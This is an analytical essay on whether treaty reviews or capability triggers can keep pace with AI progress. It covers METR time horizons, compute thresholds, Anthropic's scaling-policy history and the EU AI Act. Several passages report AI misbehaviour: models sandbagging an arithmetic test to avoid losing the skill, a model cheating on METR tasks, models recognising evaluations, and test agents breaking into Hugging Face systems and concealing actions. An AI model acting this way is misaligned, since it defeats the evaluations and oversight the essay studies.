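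Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction with 500 students in groups of ten (*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, 2014). The chips had the same costs and payments as in their pledge-and-review game, but each player had ten cheap and ten expensive chips. If a group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips in one version. In the others, a computer drew it at random from a range after everyone had contributed.

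| Threshold, in chips | Groups that made certain of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 |

The collapse between the second and third rows follows from each player's incentives. Suppose the group is on course to contribute enough for the highest possible threshold. A player who keeps one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up a payment of €0.05, for a gain of €0.95. But the missing chip raises the chance of losing €15. If the range of possible thresholds is 10 chips wide, the chance rises by 10 percentage points, which costs the player €1.50 on average, so contributing is better. If the range is 20 chips wide, the average cost is only €0.75, so keeping the chip is better. The player does better by contributing only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

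These players made a single contribution and never received better information. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) used a ten-round game with groups of six. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90 percent of groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, 30 percent of groups contributed $120. In two other versions, players received an unexpected warning halfway through that narrowed the range. When the warning narrowed it to $84–156, 40 percent of groups contributed $120, and when it narrowed it to $108–132, 70 percent did.

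With only ten groups in each version, the difference between 70 and 30 percent was not statistically significant, but the narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Even with this warning, only 20 percent of groups contributed the $132, or $22 per player, that would have made them safe. Better science therefore probably helps, but it may need to be very precise. Barrett and Dannenberg note that early warnings of climate tipping points can be wrong or come too late.

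A trigger written into a treaty can still work when the science is uncertain, because the parties choose the threshold and know exactly where it is. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups were modestly more likely to avoid the final catastrophe when they had to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game. A written threshold might likewise give governments something definite to coordinate on.

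But a threshold written into an agreement has two weaknesses that a natural one does not. It may be set too high, so that the aquifer fails while every reading is still below 250 milligrams. And governments can choose not to impose the penalty for crossing it, whereas seawater will ruin the wells whatever they decide. The students in the 150-chip game knew they would lose €15 if they fell short, but a government that expects others to waive the penalty or renegotiate the threshold has much less reason to stay below it.

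### Staying just below the line

A known threshold also gives each party a target to stay under. Suppose a country must pay for $5 million of extra conservation work if it pumps more than 25 million cubic metres in a year. A country that would have pumped 26 million may stop at 24.9 million. If the danger begins at around 25 million, the trigger has worked even though the country never had to pay for the extra work.

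But it may be cheaper to pump the last million from wells without meters, or to take the official chloride samples after heavy rain. A country that now pumps 15 million may also treat the threshold as permission to pump more. The engineering models leave this out because nobody in them can influence the quantity or misreport it.

The temptation to underreport depends on how much a country's obligation changes at the limit. With a single $5 million obligation, a country just over the limit could save the whole amount by hiding a tiny excess. If the obligation instead grew by $1 million for each million cubic metres above the limit, hiding a small amount would save very little. Independent measurement also helps by exposing underreporting, as when air samples revealed CFC-11 emissions that countries had not reported.

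Countries can do something similar under periodic review, by pumping less in the months before the experts arrive. But reviewers can look at evidence that nobody listed in advance. If several countries report 24.9 million cubic metres year after year, a review panel can ask why, even though a trigger set at 25 million will not fire.

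## Can either method keep up with AI capabilities?

Either method can keep up only if governments decide much faster than they usually do. On the newest figures, the length of software task that leading AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold between yearly reviews, and about threefold if a treaty with an event trigger took six months to change its rules. Triggers also depend on testing, because nobody can detect a dangerous ability until someone tests for it, and those tests quickly become outdated.

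### How METR measures the pace

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff time skilled professionals on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run an AI model on each task six times and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time the task takes a person:

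$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, β sets how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds on half its attempts. If β is 1 and the horizon is 40 hours, the model has an 80 percent chance on a ten-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a 160-hour one. The hours measure a task's difficulty for people, and the model usually works several times faster.

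*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. In July, the UN's scientific panel on AI estimated a doubling time of four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

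Even specialists have struggled to predict the level of AI capabilities. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Models had reached roughly 40 hours a month before the year ended.

The measurements are least reliable at the top of the range, where a treaty would most need them. In March, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, that interval covers more than 14 months of progress. METR's test suite had few very long tasks, and the model completed most of the others. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but its full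 title includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The speed of AI progress is more certain than the current level of capability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the current pace. This uncertainty is more of a problem for triggers, which depend on whether capability has reached a threshold, than for a review timetable, which depends mainly on the speed of progress.

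A second index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. After the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024, the highest score rose by 14 points a year. Models without that feature improved by 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November, five points above the previous best, or about four months' progress at 14 points a year.

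Points on Epoch AI's index can't be put directly into a doubling formula, but they do provide a check on the trend. Epoch AI finds that progress sped up by 90 percent on its own index in April 2024 and by 40 percent on METR's that October. The two agree more closely on the direction of the change than on its size. Both rely heavily on problems with checkable answers, and Epoch AI cautions that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

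### How much can change before the rules do?

Let *D* be the doubling time, *T* the time between reviews, and *L* the lag after a review opens or a trigger fires, while governments decide and bring the new rule into effect. If a change occurs just after a review, capability can grow before the rules change by a factor of

$$2^{(T+L)/D}$$

With a doubling time of four months and no lag, a five-year cycle allows 15 doublings, or about 33,000-fold growth. The table also covers the current doubling time of 3.6 months and the slow end of the UN panel's range.

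| Arrangement | D = 7 months | D = 4 months | D = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every five years, no lag | 380-fold | 33,000-fold | 104,000-fold |
| Review every year, no lag | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| Review every six months, no lag | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Review every year, six-month lag | 5.9-fold | 23-fold | 32-fold |
| Immediate trigger, six-month lag | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
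| Immediate trigger, one-year lag | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 10-fold |

A trigger that needs six months to take effect does no better than a six-monthly review that takes effect immediately, and one that needs a year does worse. The amendments to the International Health Regulations took more than 15 months to enter into force. An AI time horizon doubling every 3.6 months would have grown about 20-fold in that time. During the 30-day countdown for the Iran sanctions, the horizon would have grown by only a fifth, but this excludes the six years before the countdown began.

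The formula assumes that obligations stay fixed until someone changes them. A timetable can instead tighten them in advance, as the ozone treaty did with CFCs. If progress is steady and everyone knows its speed, a trigger has no advantage over a well-timed schedule. But small errors in the estimated speed compound. If the true doubling time is 10 percent shorter or longer than 3.6 months, growth over one year is 13-fold or 8-fold, which a drafter could probably allow for. Over five years, it is about 375,000-fold or 36,000-fold.

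The doubling time may also be shrinking. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The 3.6-month figure presumably already reflects some of this acceleration. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, a yearly review would allow about 100-fold growth, and a trigger with a six-month lag would allow tenfold growth.

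The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025, so each company has sped up once. Anthropic may simply have come later to the large-scale training behind reasoning models. If so, the recent jump is weak evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development, and the frontier need not keep accelerating. The public data are too sparse to settle this, which is a reason not to commit a treaty for many years to a timetable based on today's doubling time.

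### What does a doubling mean for risk?

Danger does not necessarily double when the time horizon doubles. The largest figures in the table do not describe real tasks. If models start with tasks that take a person a 40-hour working week, 33,000-fold growth would bring them to a task that would take one person about 650 years, which is too long to time a person doing. The yearly figure is easier to interpret, since tenfold growth would take models from one-week tasks to ten-week tasks.

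Equal multiples of the time horizon can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

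METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gap between models' performance on tidy tasks and on messier work may be closing. The newest models are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

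Companies' own data show a gap too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons, extrapolated from Epoch's index, with the tasks that models completed inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the ones the companies recorded. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons grew at the current pace, performance on real research work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months. But OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October, so the delay may be getting longer.

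These criticisms apply less to hacking, because an attack either works or it doesn't, and an attacker can often try again. Epoch's researchers gave GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, the security fixes for Firefox before they reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

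Downloadable models also set a practical deadline for a trigger to take effect. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best of them six to seven months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity. If a test finds a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model on the day of its release, and the new obligation takes eight months to apply, anyone may by then be able to download a model with similar abilities, and nobody can recall the copies.

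### A capability trigger is a test on a timetable

There is no running total of an AI model's capabilities, as there is for the krill catch. In practice, a capability trigger is a periodic test with an automatic consequence, so *T* is the time between tests and never falls to zero.

At the current pace, capability can grow 5.7-fold before the rules change if there are tests every three months and a six-month lag. Monthly tests would reduce this to 3.8-fold. Keeping the tests every three months but cutting the lag to one month would reduce it to 2.2-fold, so faster decisions would help more here than more frequent tests.

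Testing every new model on release would remove the need for fixed review dates, but it can miss months of internal use before release and later capability gains from better tools. Testers also have limited time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to complete and check the roughly 1,000 runs for a model. It skips some releases, and in May 2026 it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models it had not measured.

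METR (2026) had ten business days of access to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR noted that it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold. A treaty trigger would need testers who verify compliance with its threshold and whose reports the company could not edit.

Tests also stop being informative when models reach the top of the scale. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. A treaty that named such a test could be out of date before most parliaments had ratified it. If every new model scores close to the maximum, a threshold near the top triggers escalation for all of them, and the test has no room for a higher threshold that only more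 capable models would reach. Replacing the test is hard because many of the alternatives are poor. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

A high score may not show that the model solved the problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model exploited faults in the tests or used methods the instructions ruled out. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored those attempts. A treaty would have to set the scoring rule in advance, or governments would argue about it after each result.

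Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would identify the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it. The second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, warned that this could let dangerous abilities go undetected before release.

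Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research ran an experiment that closely resembles a treaty trigger (*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, 2024). Some models read, in files they came across during the task, that developers would remove their arithmetic skill if they scored above 50 percent. Several, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then gave more wrong answers than they did without that threat. The experiment shows that a known threshold can give the model itself, as well as its developer, a reason to stay below it. It doesn't show how often models would do this in a real safety test, because arithmetic is harmless and the researchers had arranged the scenario.

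Better access does not remove the uncertainty. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the point at which AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. METR investigated with unusually deep access, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a best estimate of about double, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed it. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

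Most of these faults lead to misses. The trigger fails to fire when a test is saturated, a model deliberately underperforms, or a developer interprets borderline evidence in its own favor. Cheating is the main exception, because it can also cause false alarms.

### Why compute thresholds age

Training compute avoids most of these testing problems, because a model's behavior cannot hide how much was used to train it, and EU law already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But the link between compute and capability changes as developers find better training methods.

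Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵-FLOP model two years later with about 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth as much, and stay well below the threshold. The 95 percent range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the reduction after two years could be anywhere from about 3-fold to 28-fold.

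Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The fall in cost overstates how quickly a limit on training compute becomes outdated, because cheaper chips lower costs without reducing the number of operations. Such a limit also doesn't count the compute that reasoning models can use after training to improve their answers.

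A fixed compute threshold catches more models as they get larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months, so more developers can afford a large training run. The threshold can also miss a small, efficient model with a dangerous ability and catch a large one that is well behind the frontier. Lowering it on a timetable would reduce the misses but add false alarms. The timetable would still need regular review, because nobody knows precisely how quickly the compute needed for a given ability halves.

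### Assessment bodies have sped up

The first International AI Safety Report was out of date before it was published in January 2025. Its experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finished writing it on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored much higher than earlier models on difficult tests, and Bengio added a note about the results.

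The team decided that a yearly report was too slow and began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, in November, covered safeguards, and the next full report came out in February 2026. The longest gap between publications that year was still more than eight months, though the ozone panels and the IPCC go years between assessments.

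In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts with a similar mix of regular and unscheduled reports. The panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The *Preliminary Report* warns that clear evidence of a danger may come too late for governments to act on it. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second dialogue, in May 2027. At the current pace, time horizons would grow about sevenfold between the two dialogues.

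The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish briefs on fast-moving issues between its annual reports, and an event prompted the first one. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), published on 21 September, the panel blames neglected security practices but is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. The incident also shows that a capability test can itself be dangerous if the agents can escape the test environment.

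The panel produced this brief within months, much faster than an annual report would have allowed. But faster assessments shorten only the time it takes to detect a problem. If experts reported every six months and governments then took two years to agree on and ratify a new rule, capability could still grow more than 300-fold before the rule applied. If the decision instead took effect in a month, capability would grow about fourfold.

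## What have AI companies, lawmakers and treaty drafters tried?

No binding AI treaty uses reviews or triggers, so the best-documented trial of either is Anthropic's safety policy. In 2023 the company promised to stop training and deploying models if their abilities became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it was struggling to show that its models were below the next threshold for dangerous abilities. It now relies mainly on scheduled reports.

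### Agreeing on "if" without agreeing on "when"

Anthropic's original promise was an if-then commitment, in which a developer names a dangerous ability and the safeguards that must be in place if a model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment.

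Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to stop users from extracting that advice and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from terrorists. A developer that could do neither should not deploy the model or even store it.

People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still accept this commitment, because those who expect it next year think strong safeguards will soon follow, while those who think it will never arrive see themselves as agreeing to little more than some testing. Koremenos explains flexible treaties in a similar way, arguing that states unsure about the future can sign an agreement that adjusts to it.

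But they still have to agree on how to tell that a model has the ability. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would be to give novices the model and see whether they made and released a weapon, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggested requiring the safeguards when tests show that a model is close to having the ability, which would cause some false alarms but miss fewer dangerous models.

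At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds, much as each government writes its own pledge under the Paris Agreement. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted frameworks.

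### A trigger that fired once

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of capability thresholds and safeguards for each. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

Anthropic's original policy combined a fixed schedule with an event trigger. The company had to test its models every three months, and also whenever "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model still needed six times more effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Because the fourfold interval was smaller than this sixfold margin, a model that narrowly passed one test would face another before it could reach that level.

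The company struggled to carry this out. Anthropic's policy updates page (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the sixfold margin. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal. In October 2024 it changed the time limit from three months to six months of accumulated improvements, because the shorter interval had pushed staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

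The 2024 version also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance. It required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold, and to add the safeguards if it couldn't. This reversed the default so that uncertainty led to the stricter outcome, as in the Iran sanctions procedure.

That default took effect in May 2025. Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model added little to the risk of chemical and biological weapons, so it turned on ASL-3, the third level of its safeguards. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky said the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Turning on the safeguards may have been a response to a false alarm, but it could still have been sensible given how bad it would be to miss a real danger.

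Eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The standard no longer required protection against employees sophisticated enough to steal a model or employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, so theft by a few insiders mattered less. That argument is plausible, but the other parties to a treaty would ask hard questions of a government that changed a standard a week before having to meet it.

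Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into giving forbidden help. The company built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for weapons-related content. Running them required help from many departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky thinks those departments would have cooperated less without a written requirement. However, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time.

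Karnofsky's account of security is more mixed. The policy led the company to hire more security staff, but it also directed much of their effort to a few measures that may not have been the best use of their time. The later safeguard levels posed a bigger problem because they implied protecting models from theft by governments. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He concludes that requirements work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The ozone treaty's record supports this, since its deadlines worked best for chemicals that had substitutes.

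### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

The next threshold that mattered was for AI research, and covered any model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, including that threshold.

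Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the technology advances, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

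The second reason matters more for designing a trigger. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop, so the people judging the evidence had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. WHO officials hesitated over Ebola for a similar reason. Karnofsky expects risk reports to be more honest when a frank answer does not automatically have such serious consequences.

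| | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine assessment | After fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of improvements | A risk report every three to six months |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Do not train or deploy, with an exception for reckless competitors | Explain the decision publicly; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Most demanding future safeguards | A commitment by the company | A recommendation for the whole industry |

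Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public list of nonbinding safety goals. If it decides to proceed partly because its rivals are just as dangerous, its board and a separate trust must also approve the risk report.

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in two cases, both involving highly capable models. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a convincing safety case, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. If even one rival is reckless, or if Anthropic can't tell, it has no commitment to delay. The company admits it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. A treaty with inspections could supply some of that information and could also bind the reckless rival.

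### Was it ever a commitment?

Many people had understood the original promise as unconditional. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI policy, included the change in a list of nine complaints about the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility, and that its costly safety decisions over the past year far outweighed Calvin's complaints.

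The old text did contain an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version extended it to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were always conditional in principle, but that Anthropic had let people believe otherwise.

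Williams and Freund disliked the update at first and became more positive on closer reading. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep. They also point out that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

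It's hard to know whether Anthropic would have paused, because it removed the obligation before anything triggered it. The critics seem right that a promise is worth little if the company that made it can withdraw it as soon as keeping it might hurt the business. But a pause by Anthropic alone might not have made anyone safer, and Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies.

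### Scheduled reports and a moving threshold

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026 and its second on 14 August, ten days before the six-month deadline. In the 186-page second report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed the classifier gap, which it might not otherwise have published.

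Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, adds event triggers to the schedule. The company must publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, it must publish within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The clause does not limit how long Anthropic can take to make that determination.

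*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is one of two outside reviews of the August report. The reviewers, working for METR, used Anthropic's internal version of the report but did not have the deeper access that METR later received. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A periodic report can therefore reach the right conclusion this year for a reason that may not hold next year.

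The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered AI's ability to speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models as of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, which is slightly longer than the latest doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete.

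Anthropic had revised that threshold twice since February. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April the company clarified that this meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made research much faster but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. The July revision took effect a week before the date that the August report assessed.

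Each revision has a reasonable explanation. The threshold is meant to detect AI progress that accelerates itself, and steady overall progress is some evidence against that. Anthropic also acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But Anthropic was revising its own threshold while close to reaching it, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was making honest corrections or changes that suited it. Not every change made the thresholds harder to reach. In May Anthropic lowered the scale of harm in its threshold for new biological weapons from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it, although it also tightened the description of what a model must be able to do.

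The public report said that AI had made Anthropic's research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. Given so much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is almost meaningless, but it let the company truthfully report a speed-up below 2.

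Crossing the threshold would only have required Anthropic to obtain an outside review if it significantly redacted its report, and METR was reviewing the report anyway. A treaty threshold that halted training would give a company much stronger reasons to dispute small differences in a measurement.

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Any trigger based on AI research raises the same problem, because the best evidence that a company has learned to automate its research may also show competitors how to do it. An international inspectorate would have to see that evidence without spreading it.

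### What one company can show about a treaty

Anthropic's experience is good evidence of how triggers work in practice. It shows how long tests take, how often definitions need revision, and that a requirement can push an organisation to build a safeguard. It also suggests that high stakes discourage people from declaring that a threshold has been crossed, although the evidence for this comes largely from people who wanted to change the policy.

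It is much weaker evidence about whether governments would keep an agreement. The main reason Anthropic gave for dropping the pause was that its competitors were not bound, and the purpose of a treaty is to bind them. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Parties to a treaty generally need one another's consent to change its terms, so they would find it harder to abandon a threshold and also harder to fix a bad one. But Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a policy, and may be more willing than most to restrain itself.

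### How the EU's threshold works

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a trigger that companies cannot change. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception.

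The law also lets the Commission designate a model that used less compute if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The compute threshold identifies clear cases quickly, and officials can add those it misses, though they may hesitate, as WHO's officials did.

Because training methods improve, the Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The ozone treaty's adjustments work in a similar way. At the latest doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six, on top of any growth while the Commission was deciding.

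The Act's scheduled reviews are slower. As adopted, it requires the Commission to reconsider the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. Reviewing the whole law more often would be a lot of work, and the slow timetable is easier to defend because the threshold can be changed between reviews.

The more detailed rules are in a Code of Practice from July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it, and those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It combines dates and events more fully than Anthropic's policy does:

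- A company must update its safety report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed.
- It must update the report sooner if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident. If the company is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change.
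- It must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

The Code also contains something close to the promise that Anthropic dropped. Signatories, including Anthropic, agree to proceed with a model only if they determine its systemic risks are acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it still has an incentive to judge generously. Anthropic uses a separate document to meet its legal obligations, and Calvin complained that this document has no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. The Commission's power to fine developers of these models was due to begin only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how strictly it will enforce the rules.

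California took a weaker approach to updating its threshold. Its 2025 law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, but the legislature has to pass any change. If the legislature does nothing, the threshold stays the same, even if models trained with less compute have become just as dangerous.

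### What opens a change in the draft treaties?

Treaty drafters have proposed reviews, triggers and immediate limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would ban training above an agreed amount of compute and require that amount to be reviewed every year.

If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as it did on average from 2012 to 2023, developers need only about 35 percent as much after a year. To keep the most capable legal model from improving, the parties would have to agree to lower the compute cap by about 65 percent at each yearly review. If they deadlocked, the cap would stay the same but allow increasingly capable models. The krill limit does not have this problem, because 620,000 tonnes is the same catch every year. A compute cap might therefore need a default that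 lowers it automatically.

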